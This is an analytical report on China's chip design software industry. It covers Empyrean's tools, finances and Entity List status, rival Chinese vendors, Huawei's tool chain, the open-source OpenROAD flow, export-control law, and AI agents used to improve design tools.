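Empyrean sells complete design flows for analog chips, memory chips, radio-frequency chips and flat-panel displays. In the analog flow, an engineer draws the circuit and its layout in Aether, simulates the circuit in ALPS and checks the layout with Argus. Other tools calculate how the wires affect the circuit and check the power supply for weak spots. Analog design was a sensible place to start, because engineers still place many of the transistors themselves and the flow doesn't need a tool that automatically places and routes billions of cells.

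Displays are Empyrean's strongest market. A display panel is a very large circuit that repeats the same pixel millions of times, and many of the factories that make these panels are in China. According to Empyrean's annual report summary for 2025, more than 90 percent of Chinese panel makers use its display design flow, as do some leading foreign ones. This is a commercial success, but the display software is of little help in designing a processor.

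Empyrean started late in digital design. In 2025 it introduced four digital tools at once: Hima Sim for simulation, Hima Time for timing signoff, Hima EMIR for power signoff and Argus SoC for layout checking. It says its products now cover 80 percent of the main tools for digital circuits. That figure counts kinds of tools, so a new timing program that no foundry has approved would count as much as PrimeTime.

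The largest gap was place and route, in the middle of the design flow. A broker's note, *业绩低于预期，受订单节奏影响* (2025), named it as the only core digital tool that Empyrean still lacked. It is probably also the hardest to add, because the software has to meet the foundry's layout rules and the timing targets at the same time, across the whole chip.

Empyrean has tried to fill the gaps in its digital design tools by investing in other companies. *华大九天(301269)：26Q3业绩明显加速 数字全流程与AI产品布局日益完善* (浦 and 陈, 2026) reports that it has invested in 芯行纪 (Xinxingji), which makes place-and-route software. *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026) reports that it also plans to pay about 219 million yuan ($32.9 million) for control of Easy-Logic, whose software makes late changes to a chip's logic so that the team doesn't have to redo the whole layout. But investing in a place-and-route company does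 not give Empyrean a flow in which synthesis, layout and timing tools share data, which Synopsys and Cadence have spent years developing.

Empyrean's foundry certifications are also uneven. Its 2025 report lists them for three tools:

- ALPS, the circuit simulator, at 8, 5 and 4 nm
- Patron, which checks power in circuits designed transistor by transistor, at 14 nm
- Argus, the layout checker, at 28 nm

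The report does not name the foundries. The ones for ALPS probably came from Samsung, which uses the name "8 nm" for one of its processes and had Empyrean in its partner program in 2022. A simulator is also easier to get certified on a new process than a layout checker, which needs its own version of every layout rule. The list contains no certification for Hima Time or the other new digital signoff tools. (Eight Empyrean tools also hold certificates for use in designing safety-critical car electronics, but those do not show that a tool matches a particular manufacturing process.)

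### Ownership, revenue and research

The Chinese state is Empyrean's main backer. China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned group, took control in 2024 and held about 35 percent of the shares through two subsidiaries in mid-2026. The national fund for the chip industry, often called the Big Fund, held another 7 percent. Empyrean also raised about 3.5 billion yuan in its 2022 share sale. It had spent about 580 million of that on a project for digital design and verification tools when the project ended in July 2025.

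| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Growth | Research spending (million yuan) | Net profit (million yuan) | Profit without one-off items (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,010 | – | 685 | 201 | 64 |
| 2024 | 1,222 | 21% | 868 | 109 | −57 |
| 2025 | 1,325 | 8% | 859 | 61 | −10 |
| January–September 2026 | 960 | 19% | 630 | 27 | −31 |

The figures for 2026 come from 苏 and 刘 (2026), *华大九天(301269)：Q3营收增长提速 发布AI平台*. Empyrean spends about two-thirds of its revenue on research, roughly twice the share at Synopsys. But its 2025 research budget was only about $130 million at the exchange rate of late 2026, a fifteenth of the nearly $2 billion that Synopsys spent in 2023. Chinese engineers cost less, which narrows the gap somewhat, and Empyrean can copy the general design of existing products. It still has to cover almost as many design steps as Synopsys with far fewer people. At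 the end of 2025 it had 1,460 employees, 1,077 of them in research and development, according to the 2025 work report of Empyrean's board.

Empyrean (华大九天, 2026) reported a loss of 73 million yuan for the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, revenue rose 30 percent and the company made a profit of 72 million yuan. But other income, mainly tax refunds and subsidies for design software projects, rose from 12.5 million to 67 million yuan in that quarter, according to 浦 and 陈. Without one-off items, the profit was 34 million yuan.

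Software sales grew by only 4.9 percent in the first half of 2026, while technical services grew by 53.9 percent. Software sales must have picked up in the third quarter, because the gross margin rose and software earns much higher margins than services. Even so, the slow growth in the first half suggests that Chinese designers did not rush to replace their American tools after the order of May 2025.

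### The Entity listing of December 2024

BIS put Empyrean on the Entity List on December 2, 2024. The listing restricts what Empyrean can receive but does not stop anyone from buying its software, so a Korean chip designer can still become a customer. Li (2026) discusses this possibility in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*.

The most serious loss for a toolmaker is probably access to other companies' technology. A new timing tool's results have to match those of the tools foundries already trust, and Empyrean now needs an export license to obtain an American one for comparison. Its Chinese customers can run both tools and report the differences, although their contracts with the American vendor may limit what they can share. Foreign foundries also have to consider whether the process data they send Empyrean contains controlled American technology.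 Empyrean belonged to TSMC's alliance of toolmakers in 2024 and had left it by April 2026. The listing is the obvious explanation, though neither company has confirmed it. The ALPS certifications may date from before the listing, so they do not show that Samsung still works with Empyrean on new processes.

The financial effect is harder to find. Revenue growth slowed from 21 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025, but the broker's note on the third quarter of 2025 attributed the slowdown to the timing of customers' orders, and growth recovered in 2026. The board said the fall in profit was mainly due to lower investment income. Most of Empyrean's customers are Chinese, so the listing threatened few of its sales and may have made the company more attractive to buyers who expected to face restrictions themselves.

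If Empyrean's purchase of Easy-Logic gives it at least half of the company, Easy-Logic will face the same license requirements that Empyrean faces under its listing once BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule returns, which could happen after January 10, 2027.

### The other toolmakers

Primarius has the best claim to international standing. Its software turns measurements of real transistors into the models that circuit simulators use, and it also sells a simulator. About half of its 2021 revenue came from outside China, and Kleinhans cites a report that TSMC, Samsung and Micron are among its customers. Foundries use modeling software early in developing a process, so Primarius has worked closer to the leading edge than most Chinese toolmakers. However, chip designers normally get the finished models from the foundry and may never need the software that made them.

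Semitronix also sells mainly to factories. It designs test structures that a foundry prints on its wafers, makes machines to measure them, and writes software that analyzes the results to find out why chips fail. Xpeedic's software simulates electromagnetic effects, such as interference between the connections in a package. This simulation has become more valuable as Chinese companies join several dies to make up for their older transistors.

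X-Epic and UniVista concentrate on verification. Both sell simulators and hardware for testing large designs, and UniVista also sells circuit-board tools and licensed design blocks. RTL verification does not need a foundry's approval, so both companies can sell to designers of advanced chips without waiting for it. Customers still need to trust the tools, because a simulator that misses a bug can ruin a chip just as a faulty timing tool can. Users have had decades to find the mistakes in the established products.

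S2C, a smaller Chinese company, builds prototyping systems, which run a chip's design on programmable chips before the chip is manufactured. Kleinhans considers these systems globally competitive, but they depend on American hardware because the largest programmable chips come from American companies.

Giga-DA works on the middle of the digital flow, including synthesis, place and route, and timing. Kleinhans traces it to the collapse of the American companies AtopTech and Avatar. Siemens bought Avatar's business in 2020 and sells its place-and-route tool as Aprisa, so Aprisa and Giga-DA's products may derive partly from the same software. Aprisa has needed years of work with TSMC to win certification for TSMC's newest processes, which suggests that Giga-DA would have a lot to do even if it started with a good program.

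### Founders, funding and mergers

Former employees of the big three founded many of their Chinese competitors. A former corporate vice president of Cadence founded Primarius, a former president of Synopsys's Chinese business founded UniVista, and a former vice president of the same business founded X-Epic. Synopsys also took a 20 percent stake in Amedac, a Chinese maker of manufacturing software started by another of its former vice presidents. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences invested too. Export controls on software could do little to stop this movement of people, much of which happened before the controls became strict.

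China's design software companies have had plenty of money. By 2022 UniVista had raised more than $404 million from over 23 Chinese investors, including the Big Fund, and X-Epic had raised more than $180 million. But the money is divided among so many companies that several are writing simulators at the same time, and each needs experienced engineers, who are scarce in China.

Buying foreign technology has become difficult. In August 2022, the British government blocked a Hong Kong company's attempt to buy Pulsic, a small British maker of layout software for custom chips, on national security grounds. UniVista was behind the bid. The purchase would have given it working software and the people who understood it, in a part of the design process where Chinese tools were weak.

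The remaining option is domestic mergers, which 吴 and 胡 (2025), in *国产 EDA 并购潮涌*, describe as a wave. Empyrean announced in March 2025 that it would buy Xpeedic, which would have added electromagnetic simulation to its tools for multi-die chips. The two sides abandoned the deal in July after failing to agree on the main terms. Empyrean's later deals have been smaller. Along with Easy-Logic and 芯行纪, it has invested in 亚科鸿禹 (Yake Hongyu), a maker of verification hardware, according to 中财网's *华大九天Q3净利暴增11倍 EDA全流程+AI落地提速* (2026).

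Synopsys and Cadence also built much of their product range through acquisitions, so the strategy is reasonable. But each already had a dominant product in at least one major step of chip design, which paid for the acquisitions and gave customers a reason to try the rest of the range. Empyrean's closest equivalent is its software for designing displays.

### Huawei's tool chain and SiCarrier

Huawei may be doing more than any merger to make the Chinese tools work together. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) reports that, according to a presentation in Beijing on November 24, 2026, Huawei had linked tools from several Chinese vendors into one chain and tested it on a real chip project. One of the vendors, Phlexing, spent several years developing its products with Huawei. Phlexing's GloryEX calculates the resistance and capacitance of a chip's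 wires, and its GloryBolt checks the power supply. Huawei also brought in foundries and packaging companies.

Phlexing's chairman, He Qing, called this the industry's first successful integration of a Chinese tool chain. He has an interest in the claim, and the report omits the process node, the full list of tools and whether the chip has been manufactured. The report is still better evidence than a product launch, because a real project exposes problems where one vendor's tool passes results to another's.

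If He is right that nobody had done this before, Huawei probably did not design its earlier chips entirely with Chinese tools. This fits the other evidence that it was still using older American tools.

Huawei's new way of stacking circuits, LogicFolding, gives China's design software companies another opportunity. Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, reports that Empyrean promoted Argus 3DIC, its new layout checker for stacked chips, as support for Huawei's approach. Researchers at Peking University have shown a prototype tool for the same purpose. Chinese vendors have a better chance here than in ordinary place and route because the method is new and Huawei cannot buy American software for it. Analysts quoted by Cao still expect progress to be difficult.

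SiCarrier, a maker of chip factory equipment with close ties to Huawei, has also entered the market. Its subsidiary Qiyunfang launched two programs in October 2025, one for drawing circuit diagrams and one for laying out circuit boards, which connect finished chips to each other. Neither program replaces a tool for designing the chips themselves, though some coverage treated them as an answer to the American controls on chip design software.

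### How far the Chinese tools reach

The table lists a leading Chinese candidate for each step and the most advanced process for which there is specific public evidence. The certifications are taken from Empyrean's own annual report.

| Design step | Chinese tool or vendor | Most advanced process | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor modeling | Primarius | Not specified | On sale; reported customers include TSMC and Samsung |
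| Circuit simulation | ALPS (Empyrean) | 4 nm | Certification |
| RTL simulation | Hima Sim (Empyrean), X-Epic, UniVista | Does not depend on the process | On sale |
| Prototyping hardware | S2C | Does not depend on the process | On sale |
| Logic synthesis | Giga-DA | Not specified | On sale |
| Placement and routing | Giga-DA, 芯行纪 | Not specified | On sale |
| Wire extraction | GloryEX (Phlexing) | Not specified | Vendor's claim of use in a Huawei project |
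| Timing signoff | Hima Time (Empyrean) | Not specified | On sale |
| Power signoff, custom circuits | Patron (Empyrean) | 14 nm | Certification |
| Power signoff, digital chips | Hima EMIR (Empyrean), GloryBolt (Phlexing) | Not specified | On sale; vendor's claim for GloryBolt |
| Layout checking | Argus (Empyrean) | 28 nm | Certification |

Chinese companies now have a product for every row, which was not true of digital signoff a few years ago. The evidence is thinnest for synthesis, place and route, and timing, the steps that largely determine a digital chip's speed. Vendors may have good reasons not to disclose more, because a Chinese customer designing a 7 nm chip for SMIC has nothing to gain from publicity. The tools could therefore support more advanced processes than the table shows, especially for layout checking. 中财网 cites a broker's figure of more than 18,000 chips taped out with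 Argus, but that number covers chips of every kind and age.

Empyrean has also added AI assistants to its tools. 苏 and 刘 describe .aix, a platform built on Chinese open-source models, in which the AI proposes a design and the signoff tools check it. This could save customers time, but the results can only be as reliable as the signoff tools.

### The Chinese share of China's market

Most estimates give the big three's share of sales in China, which was 90 percent in studies from around 2020 and between 70 and 80 percent in 2025. The rest includes sales by smaller foreign vendors, so it is only an upper limit on the Chinese companies' share, though commentators often treat the two as equal.

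Company revenues give a rough check. Kleinhans puts China's market in 2021 at between $1,372.5 million, if the big three held 90 percent, and $1,888 million, if they held 80 percent. Empyrean, Primarius and Semitronix together earned $140.6 million that year, or about $127 million without Primarius's foreign sales. Their share was therefore between

$127 million ÷ $1,888 million = 7 percent and $127 million ÷ $1,372.5 million = 9 percent.

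If the big three held 90 percent of the market in 2021, this leaves only about $10 million for all the other Chinese companies and the smaller foreign ones. That seems too little, so the big three's share that year was probably closer to 80 percent. If so, part of the apparent decline since then comes from an early estimate that was too high.

Another broker's note, *内生外延双轮驱动，EDA 龙头全流程覆盖将近* (2025), estimates the market at 14 billion yuan in 2024, and 吴 and 胡 expect 22.2 billion in 2026. Empyrean's revenue was 8.7 percent of the 2024 figure, and the 1.58 billion yuan that 苏 and 刘 forecast for 2026 would be 7.1 percent of the 2026 figure. The two market estimates may count different things, but these shares do not suggest that China's leading toolmaker is quickly taking over the market.

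The American vendors' results are mixed. Synopsys's sales in China, excluding Ansys, fell 22 percent in its 2025 fiscal year, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, who blame tighter export restrictions and local competition for older processes. Synopsys's managers said that customers it could not supply were typically turning to local companies. The drop was around $215 million, from 2024 sales of about $980 million, while Empyrean's total revenue rose by only about $15 million in 2025. Other Chinese vendors took some of the rest, and Chinese tools are cheaper, so Chinese vendors' revenue need not rise by as much as Synopsys's fell. But Cadence's sales in China beat its own forecast that year, which suggests that some of the causes of Synopsys's decline were specific to Synopsys.

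Revenue shares also leave out some of what matters for export controls. A company that buys a cheap Chinese simulator as a backup hardly changes the market figures, even though it would be better prepared for another halt in American sales. The figures also exclude unlicensed software. The broker's forecast of a 35.4 billion yuan market in 2027 partly assumes that users of unlicensed copies will start to pay, which would raise sales without changing which tools they use.

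### Can SMIC break the cycle?

Chinese toolmakers need detailed data about a foundry's manufacturing process for their timing and layout tools, but the foundry has little reason to spend engineers' time on an unproven tool. Toolmakers can prove a tool only on real chips, and customers will not risk a chip on it until the foundry supports it. TSMC and the big three have not faced this problem for a long time, because each new process starts with tools that worked on the last one.

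Kleinhans thought that Chinese foundries could make the cycle help Chinese toolmakers, since they would be more willing than foreign foundries to work with inferior local software. SMIC had also become much more dependent on Chinese customers, whose share of its revenue rose from less than 50 percent in the first half of 2016 to close to 70 percent in the first half of 2022. The number of wafers it shipped nearly tripled over the same period.

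SMIC has its own reasons to help Chinese software vendors, since it is on the Entity List and cannot count on new versions of its American tools. Huawei, a major customer for SMIC's most advanced process, is in the same position. SMIC could give the vendors its process data, run their checkers alongside Calibre on every design, and report any differences in the results. Huawei could supply the chips and accept some failures.

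Something like this appears to be happening. Empyrean says its design kits cover more than 70 percent of Chinese foundries' process nodes, and according to the research relayed by 中财网, they cover more than 80 percent of advanced Chinese processes. Empyrean's technical services, which grew 54 percent in early 2026, include writing design kits and extracting transistor models, and foundries that buy this work have to share their data with Empyrean.

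Coverage figures can mislead because a foundry has many old processes and only a few new ones. A toolmaker could support most of a foundry's processes and still lack the 7 nm process that matters most. Having a kit also does not mean that the foundry will accept the Chinese tool's result as final.

SMIC's other customers weaken its incentive, because most Chinese chip designers can still buy American tools and will want SMIC to keep supporting them. SMIC also has limited capacity for advanced chips, so it loses valuable output whenever a faulty tool ruins a design. SMIC can probably close the cycle for its own processes if Huawei keeps providing work, but progress will be slow. A chip takes one to two years to design, which leaves time for only two to four successive rounds of design and correction before the end of 2030. Test chips and parallel projects could speed this up.

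Even if a Chinese vendor succeeded completely at SMIC, it would have tools for SMIC's processes. It cannot learn to model TSMC's gate-all-around transistors there because SMIC does not make that type of transistor.

### Kleinhans's forecast

In December 2022 Kleinhans predicted that Chinese alternatives would appear fairly soon for particular design steps or types of chip, but that a competitive full flow for cutting-edge chips was highly unlikely within the decade. Empyrean had hoped to offer a flow for such chips by 2030.

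The first prediction has come true. ALPS is certified for 4 nm, Chinese display makers depend on Empyrean, and local vendors are taking sales from Synopsys at older nodes. The second still holds in December 2026. No Chinese company sells a full digital flow with certified signoff at any advanced node, and Empyrean had to invest in another company to get a place-and-route tool.

Part of his reasoning has failed, though. Kleinhans expected the October 2022 controls to keep Chinese factories at 14 nm or older processes, forcing Chinese toolmakers to work with TSMC or Samsung on anything newer, which Washington could easily prevent. But SMIC was making 7 nm chips for Huawei by 2023, so Chinese toolmakers have a domestic partner for a more advanced process than he assumed. The forecast now depends more on what "cutting-edge" means.

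Kleinhans's forecast that there would be no viable competitor will probably hold to 2030 if it refers to the processes on which Nvidia and Apple design their newest chips. No Chinese foundry has a comparable process to develop tools for, and foreign foundries have reasons to avoid working closely with a listed company. The forecast is less secure if it refers to the most advanced chips that China can make for itself. Huawei's chain suggests that a combination of Chinese vendors could cover the whole flow at 7 nm before the decade ends, though perhaps with slower or larger chips. A chain that only Huawei uses, because it has no choice, would not quite prove Kleinhans wrong. The evidence against him would be stronger if a designer that could still buy from Synopsys chose the Chinese flow instead.

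## OpenROAD and the open-source alternative

A chip designer who cannot buy commercial tools can download a complete digital design flow for free. Its central program is OpenROAD, a place-and-route tool that the US Defense Department helped fund. Anyone, including Huawei, may copy the code. How much this weakens American control depends on how good the free tools are and whether their users can get process data from a foundry.

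### DARPA's program

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, launched a program called IDEA in June 2018 to automate chip layout. OpenROAD (2022) gives the example of a University of Michigan team that needed more than ten weeks to lay out vision chips at 28 and 16 nm. DARPA wanted software that would do such a job in 24 hours without human help.

UC San Diego (2018) announced that it had won $11.3 million over four years to lead the OpenROAD project, whose partners included Qualcomm and Arm. McLellan (2019) explained in *OpenROAD*, a post on Cadence's blog, that the software was supposed to turn RTL into a GDSII file on a leading-edge process with no layout rule violations. Quality could come later, and *The OpenROAD Project* says that the layouts should "eventually" match others in power, speed and area.

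DARPA's support ended in 2023, according to a lecture by Kahng (2026), the UC San Diego professor who led the project. Liberty (2024) says in *OpenROAD Update* that Precision Innovations is the main industrial developer and is commercializing the software.

### The open design flow

OpenROAD handles the middle of the design sequence, and other free programs handle the rest:

| Step | Program | What it does |
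|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Verilator or Icarus Verilog | Runs the RTL with a testbench |
| Logic synthesis | Yosys and ABC | Yosys reads the RTL; ABC simplifies the logic and picks standard cells |
| Floorplan and placement | OpenROAD | Lays out the power grid, spreads the cells over the chip, then fits them into rows |
| Clock and timing repair | OpenROAD | Builds the clock network, strengthens weak cells and adds buffers to long wires |
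| Routing | OpenROAD | Plans a rough path for each wire, then draws its exact shape |
| Timing analysis | OpenSTA | Adds up the delays along every path |
| Layout rules | KLayout or Magic | Compares every shape with the foundry's limits |
| Layout against netlist | Netgen | Looks for missing or wrong connections |

Scripts such as OpenLane run these programs in order. The designer supplies the RTL, the timing targets and a design kit, and gets back a GDSII file.

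Some designs fail at the first step of synthesis because companies write much of their RTL in SystemVerilog, and Yosys on its own supports only part of that language. Memory is another weak point. A processor needs large blocks of it, which commercial designers usually generate with a program called a memory compiler. The open flow can build memory out of ordinary standard cells, but *ORRAM* (2026) explains that this uses more power and area, and can add so many cells that every later step slows down. An open compiler called OpenRAM makes denser memory, but somebody first has to design special cells for each manufacturing process.

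### Open kits and predictive kits

In 2020 Google, the American foundry SkyWater and Efabless, a company that arranged low-cost manufacture, published a kit for SkyWater's 130 nm process. Anyone can download it without the usual confidentiality agreement. Kleinhans notes that Google announced two more in 2022, for SkyWater's 90 nm process and a GlobalFoundries 180 nm process. IHP, a German research institute, has published a kit for its own 130 nm process.

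Chipmakers introduced 130 nm around 2001, so a competitor would learn little from these kits, but it could learn more from a 7 nm kit. Researchers who want to work on newer processes therefore use predictive kits. The best known is ASAP7, from Arizona State University and Arm. It describes a plausible 7 nm process, with realistic layout rules, cells and transistor models, but no factory runs that process, and an ASAP7 layout would break a real foundry's rules. Researchers can still use the kit to compare two algorithms under the same conditions, but not to find out whether either would work at TSMC or SMIC.

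### Chips made with the open flow

Basilisk is probably the largest chip made with only open tools, an open process design kit and open RTL. *Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a 34-square-millimeter processor that can run Linux, which IHP manufactured at 130 nm. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) still ranks it first. The chip has 4.8 times as much logic as the next largest open-flow chip that Sauter and colleagues list, and runs at 62 MHz at its normal voltage.

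Basilisk has the equivalent of 2.7 million logic gates, or about 11 million transistors at four per gate. AMD's MI455X has roughly 30,000 times as many transistors.

Placement and routing took 24 hours of computer time on a server, matching DARPA's time limit. But the designers also had to tune the software for this chip and add small obstacles to the layout to steer wires away from crowded areas. The chip used a process more than 20 years behind the leading edge. OpenROAD's developers count over 600 tape-outs on processes down to 12 nm, though many were small designs at 130 nm.

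### The closure of Efabless

A full set of masks costs more than a student or small startup can afford. Efabless put many customers' designs on one wafer so that they could share the cost, and Google paid for some of the runs. In early 2025, Efabless said that 50 academic institutions used its service and that it had taped out 80 commercial designs, according to *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble*. It shut down less than a month later. Tom's Hardware's *Efabless shuts down, fate of Tiny Tapeout chip production projects unclear* reported that the company cited "funding challenges". An expected grant had apparently not arrived.

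Tiny Tapeout, a project that fits many student and hobby designs onto a single chip, lost its way of getting chips made. Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down* says that one batch was waiting for packaging and another was still in SkyWater's factory.

Several small services have since filled the gap. Two founders started ChipFoundry to resume the SkyWater runs, and ChipFoundry (2025) announced in September that it had bought Efabless's technology and 15 patents. Tiny Tapeout warns that ChipFoundry's runs go ahead only if customers take at least half of the places. A Singapore company, wafer.space, sells access to the GlobalFoundries process. Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* gives an early price of $7,000 for 1,000 chips, and its *wafer.space GF180* reports that Tiny Tapeout's first chips from the service work. Even Cadence has planned a SkyWater 130 nm service, according to Tiny Tapeout's list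 of options.

The closure did not affect the software or the kits, which people could still copy. Access to a factory was more vulnerable, and for some months it depended on whether a few very small companies could get started.

### How far the open tools lag behind

Kahng told students that fair comparisons with commercial tools are scarce, partly because the vendors' license terms forbid customers to benchmark them. One of the best recent tests comes from the University of São Paulo. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (Freitas, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) compares Yosys and OpenROAD with Cadence's Genus and Innovus on two blocks of a chip for particle physics experiments, using the same RTL, IHP 130 nm kit and timing targets for both.

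| Block | Measure | Open flow | Cadence flow | Open flow's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet controller | Area | 0.029 mm² | 0.019 mm² | 53% |
| Packet controller | Power | 4.37 mW | 2.00 mW | 118% |
| Noise filter | Area | 0.343 mm² | 0.161 mm² | 113% |
| Noise filter | Power | 15.8 mW | 4.74 mW | 233% |

These differences are large, but the blocks are small, and the bigger one has fewer than 8,000 cells. The power figures come from simulation, since nobody had measured finished chips. Both flows met the 50 MHz target, which is slow even for 130 nm, so the test does not show which flow could have produced a faster design. Freitas and colleagues also set out to record run times but published none.

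*ForgeEDA* (2025) has better evidence on speed. It compares Yosys with Synopsys's Design Compiler on 20 designs, but Yosys could not read four of them. On the other 16, the netlists from Yosys had 20 percent longer delays and took up 77 percent more area on average. These averages make Yosys look better than it should because they exclude the four designs it could not read. The test also stops after synthesis, so it leaves out the delays of real wires.

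Part of the gap arises because the commercial tools can produce efficient circuits even from inefficient code. *SiliconGym* (2026) measures the effect of having an AI model rewrite RTL to make a circuit more efficient. In one case, the model replaced a multiplication written as shifts and additions with a plain multiplication sign. In the open flow, a combined score for power, area and delay fell to 26 percent of its old value. With Genus the score hardly changed, which suggests that Genus had already produced an efficient circuit from the original code. *CktEvo* (2026) reports the same pattern with Design Compiler, which often produced the same netlist from the original code and the AI's improved version.

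Settings also explain some of the gap. Another difference in *SiliconGym*'s tests disappeared when Yosys ran with one extra option. Basilisk's designers improved Yosys and its scripts, which reduced the cells' area by a factor of 1.6 and raised the estimated clock speed from 33 to 77 MHz. Basilisk's longest path ended up with 51 gates, only 11 percent more than the 46 in a related but not identical chip designed with commercial tools. The São Paulo test might have found a smaller gap if its open flow had received similar attention.

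For an ordinary product, the gap makes the chip more expensive but doesn't prevent its production. The price of a chip on an old process depends heavily on its area. If logic fills half of the die, the extra area in the São Paulo test would make the whole die 27 to 57 percent larger. The Shanghai company that designs chips for washing machines could probably survive that for a while, even though its competitors' chips would be cheaper, provided its foundry supplied a kit that the open tools could read. A designer of leading-edge chips can't fall back on OpenROAD, because TSMC has not certified it for its newest processes.

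### iEDA and the legal status of published code

China has its own open-source project, iEDA, which Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, develops with other Chinese institutes and universities. It covers the layout steps from floorplan to routing, includes tools for analyzing timing and power, and takes its netlists from a separate synthesis program such as Yosys. In 2023 its developers reported three tape-outs, at 110 nm and 28 nm, of chips with 700,000 to 1.5 million gates.

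The 28 nm chip is the more interesting result because foundries normally keep their 28 nm design kits confidential, so somebody with access to a foundry's data must have helped. But a tape-out doesn't prove that a chip works, and the reported sizes don't show how the chips compare with what Innovus would have produced.

Chinese developers can also take any code they want from OpenROAD, because the Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most published software. Code counts as published once the public can get it and redistribute it without restriction, and posting it on an open website is enough. Encryption software must meet extra conditions. The Entity List restricts only items that are subject to the regulations, so listed companies may download OpenROAD too.

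The exclusion does not cover unpublished code or private technical help. If Precision Innovations wrote a special version for one Chinese customer, the usual rules would apply. The exclusion also does little to help Huawei get chips made at TSMC, because TSMC's American equipment triggers the foundry ban whatever software Huawei uses.

BIS could try to narrow the exclusion, but copies of the code are already all over the world. BIS might also lose in court, because an American appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

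### Can Washington support open tools and still restrict the best ones?

Kleinhans argued in 2022 that Washington could keep its leverage at the leading edge even as open-source tools improved, because open and commercial tools serve different needs. He thought it highly unlikely that open tools would become as mature as commercial ones, or that foundries would publish their newest process design kits, before the end of the decade. On older processes, free tools would help American companies that need special chips in small numbers, such as makers of medical devices, farm machinery and military equipment. These companies cannot spread the cost of commercial tools over millions of sales.

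He also thought that export controls would protect the American lead only in the short to medium term, and that in the long run the United States would need more chip designers, whom cheap tools would help train. He compared the likely outcome to operating systems, where Linux runs most internet servers while Windows remains standard on office computers.

One objection is that open code also helps Chinese toolmakers catch up. Place and route was the largest gap in Empyrean's digital tools, and OpenROAD is a free place-and-route program. Its license lets a company build the code into a closed product and sell it. Engineers can also study the code to learn how such a tool works, which is harder with Innovus.

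Chinese researchers are already among OpenROAD's contributors. In *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (2026), Jiang, Kahng and colleagues from Fudan University and UC San Diego published a flow for designing two dies that a manufacturer bonds face to face. American vendors need an export license to sell China certain tools for this kind of work. The flow is a research framework that runs on ASAP7 and another academic kit, and Jiang and colleagues say they are not aiming for the best possible results. Still, it makes public some of the knowledge that BIS is trying to restrict.

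The objection is weaker for the core digital tools. Chinese companies already sell place-and-route software, but it has not been publicly proven on advanced processes. OpenROAD cannot supply that proof without the same foundry data.

Open tools do more to weaken a countrywide order like the one of May 2025, because an ordinary company that can finish its next chip with OpenROAD has less to fear from one. Military designers can use open tools too, but China already has other tools for older processes, so withdrawing support for OpenROAD now would gain Washington very little. Kleinhans's proposal makes more sense for a government that wants to slow China's progress on the most advanced chips than for one that wants something to trade for rare earths.

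### Design tools written by AI agents

Design tools used to take programmers years to write, and AI agents are reducing the work required. Open-source tools are well suited to testing this because agents can read and change all of the source code.

In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) used AI agents at Nvidia to rewrite ABC, the program that optimizes logic for Yosys. Their version has more than 1.2 million lines of code. One agent planned the work, and three others each rewrote a different part of the program. After every change, the system compiled the code and used a formal check to prove that the resulting circuits still did the same thing. It then ran a large set of test circuits on the ASAP7 kit, kept the changes that helped and started again.

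The final version improved the product of area and delay by 8.3 percent. The starting point was a version of ABC that already included extensions from earlier research, which had improved the score by about 17 percent. The AI model cost about $2,400 to run, not counting a cluster of 87 server nodes or the time of the researchers who wrote the instructions. The agents were good at adjusting methods that people had invented, but failed more often when they tried to add entirely new ones.

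Ghose, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents*, used OpenAI models to change OpenROAD's placement and cell-sizing code. Their best results were 5.9 percent less wire, a 10 percent shorter clock period and 19.4 percent less power, but the typical gain may be much smaller. *GR-Evolve* (2026) has agents adapt the routing code to each new chip. Synopsys and Cadence customers cannot do this themselves because they do not get the source code.

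A rough calculation shows how far such gains would go. In *ForgeEDA*'s test, Yosys trailed Design Compiler by about

1.77 × 1.20 = 2.12

in area multiplied by delay. An improvement of 8.3 percent would lower that to 1.95. It would take nine such improvements in a row to close the gap, and each is usually harder to find than the last. The two tests used different circuits and settings, so this gives only a sense of scale. But Yu and Ren's agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and newer models are considerably better at programming.

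Agents can also operate the tools, which brings DARPA's original goal closer. *OpenLayout* (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro take designs through the whole layout flow, with an average of 53 interactions with the tools. Gemini met the timing targets on small and medium designs, with few or no rule violations. The largest designs still had violations, and some missed their timing targets.

### Cheap code and closed data

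An agent improves a tool by making a change, measuring the result and repeating this many times. ABC suits this method because the ASAP7 kit is public and a formal check can catch mistakes. A timing tool for TSMC's N2 process has no comparable public test. The agent would need the N2 kit, and TSMC decides who gets it. It would also need results from a trusted tool or from real chips to compare with its own. Even if the tool cost little to write, it would still be a risk for customers without certification.

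Cheaper code weakens one of the big three's defenses, the cost of research. But a newcomer would need 11 percent of the market to pay for research on Synopsys's scale. If AI halved that share, the newcomer would still need 5.5 percent, which is more than any smaller vendor has in a core category. The big three also have the same AI models a newcomer would use, along with process data and decades of customers' bug reports. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) finds that their new agents all depend on their older tools, and *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reports the same of GPT-Synopsys. An agent may need more software licenses than an engineer, because it may try hundreds of layouts overnight where an engineer would try three.

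Cheaper software development could make the most difference in China, where experienced engineers are scarce. With process data from SMIC and designs from Huawei, an agent could work on a timing or layout tool for SMIC's 7 nm process much as Yu and Ren's agents worked on ABC. Checking the tool's predictions would still require test chips, each of which takes months to come back from the factory.
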